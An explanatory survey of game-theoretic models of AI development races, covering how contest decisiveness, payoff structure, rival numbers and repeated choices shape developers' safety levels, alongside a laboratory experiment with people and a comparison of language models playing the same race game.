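In both models so far, only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause one, for example by running a risky test before the race ends. They weight the winner's safety level by γ, between 0.5 and 1, and the loser's by 1 − γ. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, safety equals the earlier formula multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e), capped at 1.

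With e = 1 and γ = 0.5, each state chooses half as much safety as the earlier formula gives, before the limit applies. The winner's prize now depends partly on its rival's precautions, so each state benefits less from its own but still gives up just as much performance for them. Safety falls but remains partial, because a disaster still destroys the prize.

Safety also falls when states lose less from a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues let this loss vary between states. They assume that democracies want to avoid disasters more than autocracies do, citing evidence that democracies take more care to limit casualties in war, but their model doesn't test whether this holds in technology races. They find that a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it responds to the autocracy's corner-cutting.

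All of these results depend on a linear tradeoff between safety and capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues called the linear cost of safety a restrictive assumption in an August 2023 manuscript of the paper, and cited work by Trager and others in which states choose more safety when the tradeoff is more concave. The published article omits that remark.

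## How abruptly does safety fall as competition tightens?

A more concave tradeoff brings more safety only at some levels of competition. How quickly safety falls as competition tightens also depends on how bad a disaster would be for the developer.

A model of two developers with equal capability, x, can separate these influences. Each developer's performance is x − s^ρ, and the logistic rule sets their chances of winning. Competition tightens as decisiveness, m, increases. There are four cases, because the frontier can be straight (ρ = 1) or curved (ρ = 2) and the payoff can be multiplicative or additive. The results are new calculations rather than published findings, although theorems about other contests provide a check on some of them.

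### When a disaster destroys the prize

The earlier formula for two equal states, s = 2/(me), where e is enmity, balances the gain and the loss from a tiny cut in safety, ε. On a curved frontier, such a cut raises performance by ρ·s^(ρ−1)·ε instead of by ε, so the expected gain becomes:

ε × m·e·ρ·s^ρ / 4

The expected loss is still ε/2, and setting the two equal gives:

s = min{1, (2/(meρ))^(1/ρ)}

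The payoff has a single peak on both frontiers, so a larger change in safety doesn't pay either. The table takes e = 1.

| Decisiveness m | Safety, straight frontier | Safety, curved frontier (ρ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

On the curved frontier, safety starts to fall at m = 1 instead of m = 2, because a developer at full safety that gives up 0.01 of safety gains about 0.02 of performance, twice as much as on the straight line. At s = 0.25, the same cut gains only 0.005, half as much as on the straight line, so the developer has less reason to cut further. Doubling m therefore halves safety on the straight frontier but divides it by only about 1.4 on the curved one.

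Emery-Xu and colleagues cited the claim that a more concave tradeoff brings more safety. For these two curves, the claim holds only when m is above 4. When m is between 1 and 4, developers on the curved frontier are less safe than those on the linear one.

Enmity (e) and decisiveness (m) enter the formula only as a product, so doubling either one reduces safety by the same amount. For example, two developers with e = 0.5 and m = 8 choose the same level of safety as two with e = 1 and m = 4.

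*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the same kind of payoff in a more detailed model of the present industry. Three AI labs choose how much of their computing power to put into capability research, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stands to gain. When the labs compete under the logistic rule to arrive first, they take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the transition to 69 months and lower that probability to about 4%.

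Gan then removes the contest for the prize but still has each lab ignore the harm it does to the others. That alone closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe probability. The contest's share drops to 65% when Gan averages over the two possible orders of removing these forces. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that labs would put half their computing power into research. The exercise therefore suggests how much of the danger competition could explain, but it can't show how strong competition really is.

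### When the developer pays for harm separately

Now let a disaster leave the prize intact. Winning is worth V more than losing, and a disaster caused by the developer's own system costs it D, whether or not it wins the race. If q is its chance of winning, its expected payoff is:

V·q − D·(1 − s)

Suppose V is $100 billion and D is $24 billion, so D/V = 0.24, and the frontier is straight. Each 0.1 of safety is then worth $2.4 billion to a developer. If both developers are at full safety and m = 0.9, cutting safety by 0.1 raises one developer's chance of winning by about 2.25 percentage points. That gain is worth about $2.25 billion, which is less than the value of the safety given up. At m = 1.1 the same cut gains about $2.75 billion, which is more than the $2.4 billion given up, so the developer is better off making it.

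In general, a small cut from full safety adds m/4 times its size to the chance of winning. Each further cut adds less, because the developer is already ahead. If the smallest cut doesn't pay, no larger one does, so both developers stay at full safety only if:

D/V ≥ m/4

This is the linear case of a contest that *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) analyses for armies. Resources committed to a battle correspond to cuts in safety. When the prize is small enough relative to the cost and to the randomness of battle, an army does best to commit nothing, whatever the other side does. Under the same condition, a developer does best to choose full safety, even against a reckless rival.

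At the other end, suppose that neither developer takes any precautions. One of them could add some safety, and the first tenth it adds would lower its chance of winning the most, since the race is even at that point. Later tenths lower it less, because the developer is already behind. If adding safety pays at all, then, it pays best to go all the way to full safety. That saves D and costs ½·tanh(m/2) of the chance of winning. (The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows.) Both developers therefore stay at zero safety only if:

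D/V ≤ ½·tanh(m/2)

At m = 1.1, returning to full safety would save a developer $24 billion but cost it about $25.0 billion in expected winnings, so it stays at zero safety. At m = 1, the cost falls to $23.1 billion, so the developer returns to full safety.

### The band with no stable pair of choices

There is a gap between the conditions for full safety and zero safety. With D/V = 0.24, full safety is an equilibrium up to m = 0.96, and zero safety is an equilibrium from about m = 1.05 upward. Between those values, no pair of definite safety levels is an equilibrium.

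When m = 1, two developers at the same safety level above zero each gain from a small cut in safety, because a cut of 0.1 is worth $2.5 billion and costs $2.4 billion. So they can't settle on any shared level above zero, and at zero each would rather return to full safety. Unequal levels don't last either. The best reply to a fully safe rival is a safety level of 0.59, the best reply to 0.59 is 0.19, and the best reply to 0.19 is full safety again.

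Ewerhart describes the same pattern in battle. Each side raises its commitment to stay a fixed distance ahead of its opponent. Once the opponent's commitment reaches a critical size, the best response drops abruptly to zero.

An equilibrium still exists if developers can randomise. At m = 1, each chooses full safety 34% of the time and a safety level of 0.29 the rest of the time, so average safety is about 0.53. As m rises through the band, the lower level falls towards zero. Average safety falls gradually from 1 to about 0.36, then drops abruptly to 0 when m passes 1.05.

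This agrees with Ewerhart and Sun (2018), who prove in *Equilibrium in the symmetric Hirshleifer contest* that two equal contestants under the logistic rule have exactly one equilibrium. That equilibrium involves a finite number of effort levels, always including zero, which corresponds to full safety. Effort has no upper limit in their contest, whereas a developer can't cut its safety below zero. This limit makes no difference inside the band, but it allows both developers to settle at zero safety beyond the band.

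Ewerhart offers a more realistic route to the same result, since companies don't decide at random how careful to be. Each side repeatedly makes its best reply to the other's past choices, and the frequencies of their choices approach those of the randomised equilibrium. A developer behaving this way would be careful with some releases and careless with others.

How sudden the collapse is depends on how large the harm is compared with the prize.

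| D/V | Full safety up to m = | Zero safety from m = | Rise in m between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.4% |
| 0.24 | 0.96 | 1.05 | 9% |
| 0.4 | 1.60 | 2.20 | 37% |
| 0.49 | 1.96 | 4.60 | 134% |
| 0.5 or more | 4D/V | never | no limit |

When the harm is small, developers want to cut safety at a low value of m, where the chance of winning rises at an almost constant rate with performance. The race is then close to the single developer's problem with constant rates, so safety jumps from full to none. When the harm is larger, competition has to be more decisive before anyone cuts safety, and a developer that is far ahead or far behind then gains much less from each cut than one in an even race. This curvature in the winning probability widens the band. If the harm is at least half the prize, zero safety is never stable, however decisive the competition.

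So the common claim that developers choose either full safety or none holds best for developers with little to lose. When the harm is 0.49 of the prize, m has to more than double from the point where developers stop choosing full safety to the point where they start choosing none.

### When the frontier is curved as well

With ρ = 2, a cut of ε from a shared safety level s raises performance by 2sε and the chance of winning by m·s·ε/2. Setting the value of this equal to the expected harm, D·ε, gives:

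s = min{1, 2D/(Vm)}

With D/V = 0.24, safety starts to fall at m = 0.48. Safety is 0.48 at m = 1, 0.24 at m = 2 and 0.12 at m = 4. The decline is continuous because each further cut in safety adds less performance than the one before.

The formula comes from comparing small changes in safety, and Ewerhart's sudden drop in the best response is a reason to check large ones too. Here a developer never gains by cutting safety further, so the only large change that might benefit it is a return to full safety. If the harm is no more than half the prize, that return brings no gain at any value of m, so the smooth decline is a true equilibrium.

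If the harm D is more than half the prize V, safety declines smoothly only up to some value of m. With D = V, it falls from 1 at m = 2 to about 0.62 at m = 3.2. Beyond that, each developer would switch to full safety if its rival stayed at the level given by the formula. At m = 4, for example, the formula gives 0.5. A developer that switches from there to full safety cuts its chance of winning from 50% to about 5%, but it also avoids an expected loss of half of D, so it comes out slightly ahead. No shared safety level is then stable, even though the frontier is curved.

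The next table shows how much m must rise in each of the four cases between the point where safety starts to fall and the point where it reaches 0.1. It uses e = 1 for the multiplicative payoff and D/V = 0.24 for the additive one.

| Payoff | Frontier | Safety starts to fall at m = | Safety reaches 0.1 at m = | Rise in m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | straight | 2 | 20 | 10 times |
| Multiplicative | curved | 1 | 100 | 100 times |
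| Additive | straight | 0.96 | 1.05, where it drops to 0 | 1.09 times |
| Additive | curved | 0.48 | 4.8 | 10 times |

The starting points depend on the chosen values of e and D/V, so they are weak evidence of which payoff is safer. The last column is more informative. On the curved frontiers and with the multiplicative payoff, it does not depend on these values, provided that D is at most half of V in the additive case.

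A 1% rise in m lowers safety by 1/ρ percent when the payoff is multiplicative and by 1/(ρ−1) percent when it is additive, as happened for the single developer when the stakes rose. Switching from an additive payoff to a multiplicative one, where the prize can be destroyed, therefore slows the fall in safety as much as adding 1 to the frontier's exponent. For example, a race with a multiplicative payoff and a straight frontier (ρ = 1) loses safety at the same rate as one with an additive payoff and ρ = 2.

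Curvature therefore also matters much more under the additive payoff. With a multiplicative payoff, lowering ρ from 1.1 to 1 reduces the required rise in m from a factor of about 13 to a factor of 10. With an additive payoff, the required rise is only a factor of 1.26 at ρ = 1.1, and at ρ = 1 the fall in safety becomes a jump.

### When the best performer always wins

As m grows without limit, the better performer is certain to win. Between otherwise equal developers, that is the less safe one. The size of its lead no longer matters, and neither does the curvature of the frontier.

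With a multiplicative payoff, safety then falls to zero for any ρ. With an additive payoff, the race becomes an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid but only the highest gets the prize. Ewerhart proves that payoffs under the logistic rule approach those of this auction as luck vanishes. A developer's bid is the expected harm it accepts, D·(1 − s), so the highest possible bid is D.

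*The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) gives the outcome when bids have no upper limit, and lists research races among the auction's applications. There is no equilibrium in which each bidder settles on a single bid. When two bidders value the prize equally, each bids a random amount between zero and that value, with every amount equally likely. On average, their bids add up to the value of the prize and neither bidder gains anything.

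For developers, this applies when the harm D is at least as large as the prize V, because nobody would accept an expected harm greater than the prize. If D is twice V, each developer chooses a safety level between 0.5 and 1, with every level equally likely, so the average is 0.75. If D equals V, the range is 0 to 1 and the average is 0.5.

The limit on cutting starts to matter when D is smaller than V. The outcome then follows from Che and Gale's *Caps on Political Lobbying*, which studies legal limits on lobbyists' spending. The paper assumes that one lobbyist values the prize slightly more than the other, and the results for equal developers are the limit as that difference disappears. If the cap is below half the prize, both lobbyists spend up to the cap. If it is between half the prize and the full prize, they randomise between spending the cap and spending some smaller amount, and neither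 ever chooses an amount in a range just below the cap.

So two developers take no precautions when D is less than half of V. When D is three quarters of V, each takes none half of the time and otherwise picks a level between one third and full safety, for an overall average of one third. In this middle range, average spending is the same with a cap as without one, so average safety is 1 − V/(2D) whenever D is above half of V. It rises from 0 without a jump as the harm grows. Safety can therefore respond gradually to D when m is very high, even if it collapses suddenly as m increases.

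The total harm that the two developers expect to bear, 2D·(1 − s) on average, equals the prize V throughout this range. If D doubles, disasters become half as likely but each does twice as much harm, so the total stays the same.

Che and Gale assume that a tie gives each side an even chance, which matters here because both developers often end up at exactly zero safety. Szech (2015), in *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions*, finds that every other tie-breaking rule gives a different set of equilibria. If governments or customers favoured one developer when two systems performed equally well, the predicted safety levels would change.

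### More rivals and unequal rivals

Competition can also tighten because more developers join. With n equal developers and a multiplicative payoff, the argument about small cuts gives:

s = min{1, (n/((n − 1)·meρ))^(1/ρ)}

On a straight frontier with m = 4 and e = 1, safety is 0.5 with two developers, 0.375 with three and about 0.31 with five, and it never falls below 0.25 however many join. Adding rivals to a two-developer race can therefore at most halve safety on a straight frontier, whereas raising m can bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

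With an additive payoff, extra rivals can make developers more careful. At m = 1 with a straight frontier, two developers stay at full safety if D/V is at least 0.25, and five do so if it is at least about 0.20. This happens because each developer bears the consequences of its own safety cuts whether it wins or loses, and in a crowded field a cut is less likely to change the result. Extra rivals have the opposite effect with a multiplicative payoff, because a developer with a small chance of winning seldom bears the consequences of its own cuts.

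When the best performer always wins, identical developers can choose opposite extremes of safety. Che and Gale find that, with a cap and several bidders, some may spend the full cap while the rest spend nothing. Suppose three developers compete and D is 0.4 of V. If two take no precautions, each has half a chance of the prize and expects to gain 0.1 of V. The third stays at full safety, because joining them would give it only a third of a chance, which is worth less than the expected harm.

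A straight frontier and an additive payoff rule out stable partial safety only if the developers are also equal. Suppose m = 1, and D/V is 0.24 for one developer and 0.3 for the other, perhaps because the second faces stricter courts. Full safety is best for the second, whatever its rival does. The first then has a single best reply, a safety level of 0.59, which gives it a 60% chance of winning. Neither gains by changing its choice, so the outcome is stable with one developer at partial safety.

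Ewerhart calls this pattern "submission". It has the same form as Hirshleifer's example in which one side commits effort and the other commits none. If the more cautious side is a little more tempted, Ewerhart finds a stage called "insurgency", in which the stronger side commits a fixed amount while the weaker one usually does nothing and occasionally attacks with more than its opponent has committed. In *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, Ewerhart and Sun (2024) likewise find that, among several players, at most one makes any effort when luck plays a large or moderate part, and some randomise when it plays a small one.

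### Which harms are additive and which are multiplicative?

Fines and damages are the clearest additive harms. A company that pays a fine after an accident keeps its product and its customers, and a court can order it to pay even if a rival dominates the market. Harm to outsiders is additive too, but only to the extent that the developer cares about it or has to pay for it.

Gan excludes these outside losses from the labs' objectives and notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, sets no penalties. If a developer faces no penalty for these losses and has nothing else at stake, D is zero, and the formulas give zero safety at any level of decisiveness above zero, whether the frontier is straight or curved.

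A harm is multiplicative if it takes the prize away, for example when the company closes or loses its right to operate, or when loss of control over an AI system leaves nobody able to enjoy the winnings. The payoff in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* resembles the ruin of a single firm, since a disaster does not affect the rival's points.

Some penalties change type as they grow. A company can't pay more than it owns, so a fine large enough to bankrupt it also takes the prize, and raising the fine further doesn't increase the company's loss. The additive formulas therefore fit best when D is small compared with the company's wealth, though for a rich company that may still be a very large sum.

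Other harms fall on a developer only if it wins. A lawsuit over a widely used system is an example, because a system that loses the race may never have enough users to cause much damage. The developer's payoff is then q·(V − D·(1 − s)), and on a straight frontier two equal developers choose:

s = 2/m + 1 − V/D

with safety again limited to the range from 0 to 1. If D equals V, this becomes 2/m, the multiplicative result at e = 1. If D is smaller, part of the prize survives a disaster, and safety reaches zero at a finite value of m. With D at 0.24 of V, it falls from 1 at m = 0.48 to 0 at m = 0.63. With D at half of V, the fall runs from m = 1 to m = 2, and with D at 0.9 of V from m = 1.8 to m = 18.

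In this version, developers choose partial safety on a linear frontier even though the harm is subtracted from a prize that they keep. Safety collapses suddenly in the additive case because the developer bears the harm whether it wins or loses, so a given cut in safety hurts it by the same amount however likely it is to win.

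## What changes when developers choose repeatedly, or can only choose safe or unsafe?

In the earlier models, a developer chooses a safety level once, anywhere from none to full. Real developers can change course as they watch their rivals, and some of their decisions have only two options, such as releasing a system or holding it back. Two very different outcomes can both be stable when developers choose repeatedly. If they have only two options, every choice is a corner choice, whatever the shape of the tradeoff.

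### Choosing a speed at every moment

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. They start from Anthropic head Dario Amodei's call to "pace the frontier", that is, to slow capability work so that safety research can catch up.

Each firm continuously chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and its surrounding institutions, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of disaster per year, called the hazard, depends on how far that firm is above the threshold, so the hazard continues during a pause. Each unit of a firm's own capability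 raises its profit by a proportion α, and each unit of its rival's lowers it by a smaller proportion β.

For example, suppose that a year of racing raises a firm's profit by about 20% (α = 0.2), and a year of racing by its rival lowers the firm's profit by about 10% (β = 0.1). Suppose also that the threshold rises at half of full speed (g = 0.5) and that firms discount future profit at 30% a year. These values match one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations if a unit of time is ten years.

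A firm that is ahead does best to race for a while and then pause. At any speed, going slightly faster adds the same capability and takes the firm the same distance further from the threshold, so the value of extra speed doesn't depend on the speed already chosen. The leader therefore races if extra speed has a positive value and stops if it has a negative one, just as a single developer on a straight frontier chooses full safety or none because every unit of safety is worth the same.

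The race comes before the pause because capability gained early earns profit for longer. The hazard in the model also rises by less with each step above the threshold, which makes a quick run followed by a full stop more attractive than staying slightly above it. The follower catches up during the pause, which the leader accepts because the two firms can then proceed together without risk. The best length of the initial race may be zero, and if the threshold is too far behind, the leader never stops.

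Two tied firms can still settle on a partial speed. Below the threshold, progress carries no risk, so both race. Slightly above it, both prefer to pause and wait. On the threshold, they stay there only by advancing at speed g, which is 0.5 in the example. Fudenberg and Koh call this pacing. The firms' speed is an interior choice, but their safety level is a corner choice of 1 because they face no hazard on the threshold. Firms that race forever are at the other end. With a hazard of 7.5% a year, they have a 47% chance of avoiding disaster for ten years, and that chance falls towards zero over longer periods.

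### Racing only, pacing only, or either

Whether firms pace or race depends on the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on the two firms' current positions and the threshold. In the simplest case, the hazard is constant above the threshold.

Racing adds 1 − g more capability per year than pacing, so if both firms race, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), which is 5% a year in the example. If the hazard is below 5%, racing together is worth more than pacing, and pacing can't last because either firm could race alone. That firm would set the frontier, so it would face the same hazard as in a joint race and earn at least as much.

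The second cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race regardless. If that firm is ahead and slows to g for a moment, it gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth, or 10% a year, and avoids the hazard. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is above 10%. Between the two cutoffs, pacing and racing are both equilibria.

The table applies these formulas to the example. Values are in years of current profit, for two firms that start tied at the threshold. The fifth column gives the longest time that tied firms above the threshold would wait for it to rise to their level rather than keep racing.

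| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibria | Longest wait | Longest deployment lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.35 | 4.00 | racing only | none | none |
| 6% | 3.85 | 4.00 | racing or pacing | 4.5 months | 11 months |
| 7.5% | 3.64 | 4.00 | racing or pacing | 10 months | 2.7 years |
| 9% | 3.45 | 4.00 | racing or pacing | 15 months | 6.1 years |
| 12% | 3.13 | 4.00 | pacing only | 22 months | any |

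In the middle rows both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, the hazard grows with distance and is equivalent to a constant 9% a year in the units used here. A leader starts slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader slows until the rival catches up and then races again, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. This 1.5% difference is enough to keep both firms racing. The leader would slow if it expected the rival to pace after catching up.

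The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so it widens as each firm's progress hurts the other more. Raising β from 10% to 15% lowers the first cutoff from 5% to 2.5% and leaves the second at 10%. Pacing becomes possible at lower hazards because both firms earn less when they race together, but racing remains just as stable. Over a wider range of hazards, the outcome therefore depends on what the firms expect of each other.

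Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. In another version of the model, a new capability earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after a deployment lag. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before the other responds. The last column of the table gives the longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator.

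Fudenberg and Koh's results depend on the disaster being shared. Each firm's future profit is multiplied by its chance of survival, and a firm that slows the frontier protects its rival as well as itself. They leave out any harm to outsiders and note that firms that cared about it would find pacing easier to sustain.

### When the only options are safe and unsafe

Another line of models lets developers choose only between safe and unsafe development in each round. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two companies racing through a fixed number of steps. A SAFE company pays a cost and moves at speed 1. An UNSAFE company avoids this cost and moves at a higher speed σ, such as 1.5, but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. The first to finish wins a large prize, and companies that finish together split it.

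Most strategies are fixed for the whole race. A company is always safe or always unsafe, or it starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. The risk of a setback grows in proportion to the share of unsafe rounds, so the model could handle a company that is unsafe in 30% of them, but no strategy on the list is designed to do that. All-or-nothing behaviour is an assumption of the model and would appear whether the tradeoff was linear or curved.

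Han and colleagues then simulate a population of 100 companies that imitate whichever strategies earn more. When the race is short and the prize dominates, a risk above 1 − 1/σ means everyone would be better off if all were safe, but imitation leads the population to safety above a higher level, 1 − 1/(3σ). Above that higher level, a safe company earns more than an unsafe one against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

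The payoffs determine the range of risk in which both outcomes are stable, which neither of those levels gives. If all companies are safe and one switches to unsafe, it takes the whole prize instead of half and gets it σ times as fast, so it gains by switching unless the risk is above about 1 − 1/(2σ). If all are unsafe, a lone safe company never wins, so it gains nothing by being safe unless disaster is almost certain. With σ = 1.5 and the values that Han and colleagues use for the short race, the result is as follows.

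| Risk of a setback for an always-unsafe company | Better for everyone | Stable outcomes | Where imitation leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.33 | all unsafe | all unsafe | all unsafe |
| 0.33 to 0.66 | all safe | all unsafe | all unsafe |
| 0.66 to 0.78 | all safe | both | all unsafe |
| 0.78 to 0.98 | all safe | both | all safe |

If the race is very long, income from each round matters more than the prize. Safe strategies then take over, even when the risk is low enough that taking more risks would make the companies richer on average.

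How often companies develop unsafely also depends on who competes with whom. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models companies that interact only with their neighbours in a network and are either always safe or always unsafe. On a regular grid, where every company has the same number of neighbours, the results barely differ from those of Han and colleagues. Unsafe development is much rarer on networks in which a few companies have very many connections. This suggests that regulators could concentrate on a few well-connected firms, but the finding comes from simulations of fixed strategies, not data on real companies.

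### What people did in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of paid volunteers played a game of this kind. Every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. From the fifth round onward, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2. Only the winner then risked losing everything, with a probability equal to a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe.

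The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Of 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 of them made from the second round onward.

If players could only be always safe or always unsafe, the earlier thresholds of 51.5% and 92.1% would apply. The 60% and 90% groups fell between these thresholds, where all-safe and all-unsafe are both equilibria.

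If players may also start with one move and then copy their rival, all-safe is not an equilibrium in any of the three groups, because one unsafe round is enough to win. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who is unsafe once against an always-safe rival faces a risk of only 10%. That player can expect about 99 points, against 59 for staying safe. A game that allows only full safety or none leaves out this incentive to be unsafe once.

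At 90%, the equilibrium strategy is to start safe and then copy the rival. Against an always-unsafe rival, this player ends half a step behind and never faces the risk. In nine rounds it collects 16.6 points, while two always-unsafe players can expect 6.8 each.

| Maximum risk | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibria with two fixed strategies | all unsafe | all safe, or all unsafe | all safe, or all unsafe |
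| Equilibria when players may copy | start unsafe | start unsafe | start safe, then copy |
| Unsafe choices in the evolutionary model | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| Unsafe choices by people | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |

The third row shows a model in which simulated players imitate successful strategies and respond strongly to differences in payoff. It predicts that safety collapses somewhere between 90% and 60%, but there was no such collapse among the volunteers. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and the data did not support it. To match their model to the data, they had to make imitation so noisy that players would copy a strategy earning 20 points more only about 55% of the time.

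Participants acted somewhat less safely at the 10% risk than at the higher risks, but this is weak evidence that risk mattered. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The differences between groups are no longer statistically significant after adjustment for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

Individual players mixed safe and unsafe rounds. If the average of 56% unsafe choices had come from some players who always chose Unsafe and others who never did, a player's last choice would have strongly predicted the next one. It predicted almost nothing once the analysis controlled for the rival's last choice and the positions in the race. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival's last choice had been Unsafe.

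The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. In the most detailed analysis, a player who was ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe after two safe choices, but the result is barely significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance when the player's first move is left out. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers describe all these findings as exploratory.

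### What language models did in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with 340 of the human players in the same two-player race. Each model supplied 60 sequences of choices. The average share of Unsafe choices over the first five rounds was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. It was between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models, and 56% for people.

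People and models differed more in their spread than in their averages. At every risk level, some people almost never chose the unsafe option and others almost always did, while most models stayed within a narrow range. An algorithm found eleven common patterns in the sequences of choices, leaving about 13% of the sequences unassigned. People's sequences appeared in all eleven patterns, while all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two.

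Claude Opus 5 came closest to the all-or-nothing pattern. It chose Unsafe in essentially every decision at a maximum risk of 10% and in essentially none at 90%. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33% is what we would expect if it also chose Safe at 60%. This policy is sensible when two copies of the same model race each other. At 10%, two unsafe players can expect 61.2 points each, compared with 59 for two safe ones, but two safe players do better once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%. Three risk levels are too few to show whether the model's behaviour jumps at some point or changes quickly over a range.

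These results are limited evidence about strategy for several reasons. Sixty runs of one model with the same instructions are closer to one decision-maker observed 60 times than to 60 different people, so some narrowness is expected. The models' choices also depended heavily on the instructions. Telling a model that its company's executive was highly tolerant of risk, instead of highly averse to it, raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's own tolerance for risk, measured with a choice of gambles before the race, was almost unrelated to how they played.

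Pham and colleagues also tested how well one smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about updating the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. They did not run this test on the seven models in the main comparison, so how well those models understood the game remains uncertain.

The models also raced in groups of three to five. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. Pham and colleagues caution that adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

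### What a two-option menu can reveal about the tradeoff

If a developer can choose only s = 0 or s = 1, we can't infer the frontier's curvature from its choices. The frontier p = 1 − s^ρ has the same endpoints for every value of ρ, and the curves differ only at intermediate values of s, which the developer can't choose.

Repeating the choice creates intermediate levels of safety, but the tradeoff between risk and progress is always linear. In the experiment, each unsafe round added half a step of progress and a fixed amount of risk, so a player who was unsafe in half of the rounds had half the maximum risk and half the maximum extra progress. The design made the tradeoff linear however people played.

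Many of the volunteers chose partial safety when they faced a linear tradeoff, which is relevant to the claim that such tradeoffs lead developers to choose full safety or none. But the payoff was multiplicative, because a setback took away the prize, and earlier sections showed that partial safety can then be rational even when the tradeoff is linear. People may also have mixed their choices because they copied each other, experimented or misunderstood the game. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

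To test the effect of curvature, an experiment must offer at least one option besides safe and unsafe. For example, players could have a half-safe move with half the risk of an unsafe one. On a straight frontier, this move would advance them 1.25 steps, the same as alternating between safe and unsafe moves would on average. On the curve with ρ = 2, it would advance them 1.375 steps, more than alternating would. An experiment could give some groups the 1.25-step version and the rest the 1.375-step version, then test whether players with the 1.375-step version changed their choices less as the risk changed.

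### Why a collapse may not reverse

Where two equilibria exist, the one developers reach can depend on past conditions as well as current ones. Economists and physicists call this hysteresis, and it means that undoing the cause of a change may not undo the change.

For example, suppose that many companies play the two-strategy version of the laboratory game in pairs. All are safe, and the maximum risk for an unsafe company is 95%. If that risk falls to 70%, being safe is still the best reply to a safe rival, so the companies stay safe. If it falls to 50%, every company gains by switching, and they all become unsafe. If it then returns to 70%, they stay unsafe, because a lone safe company would lose the race. Without coordination, they become safe again only if the risk rises above 92.1%.

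Between the thresholds, a large enough group of companies could restore safety by switching to it together. With a maximum risk of 60%, about 68% of companies would have to be safe before safety became the better choice for the rest. That share falls to about 40% when the maximum risk is 70%, and to 3% when it is 90%. A modest increase in the penalty for recklessness may therefore have little effect by itself but a large one if some companies also agree to be safe.

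In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a slowdown in safety research can start a similar sequence. In the earlier example, with a hazard of 7.5% a year, firms may be pacing at g = 0.5. If they treat each change in g as unexpected and permanent, a slowdown to g = 0.2 makes both firms race, because pacing is no longer an equilibrium. If g then recovers to 0.5, pacing is an equilibrium again, but so is racing, and a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. At this hazard, racing from the threshold stops being an equilibrium only when g exceeds 0.625.

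By then the firms have also moved past the threshold. After seven months of racing at g = 0.2, the threshold would take about 11 months to catch up at g = 0.5, but the firms would wait only 10. Even an agreement to pace would fail, because each firm would rather keep racing. If g rose to 0.65 instead, a race that had already lasted about 13 months would continue. Delay does lasting damage here because the hazard depends on the distance already travelled as well as the current speed.

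A sudden collapse in safety can be reversible. In the one-shot race with an additive payoff and a straight frontier, zero safety is an equilibrium only when decisiveness is above the level at which safety collapses, so safety would recover if decisiveness fell back below that level. Under the multiplicative payoff, safety declines smoothly as decisiveness rises and would also recover if decisiveness fell, because the formula gives one safety level for each value of decisiveness.

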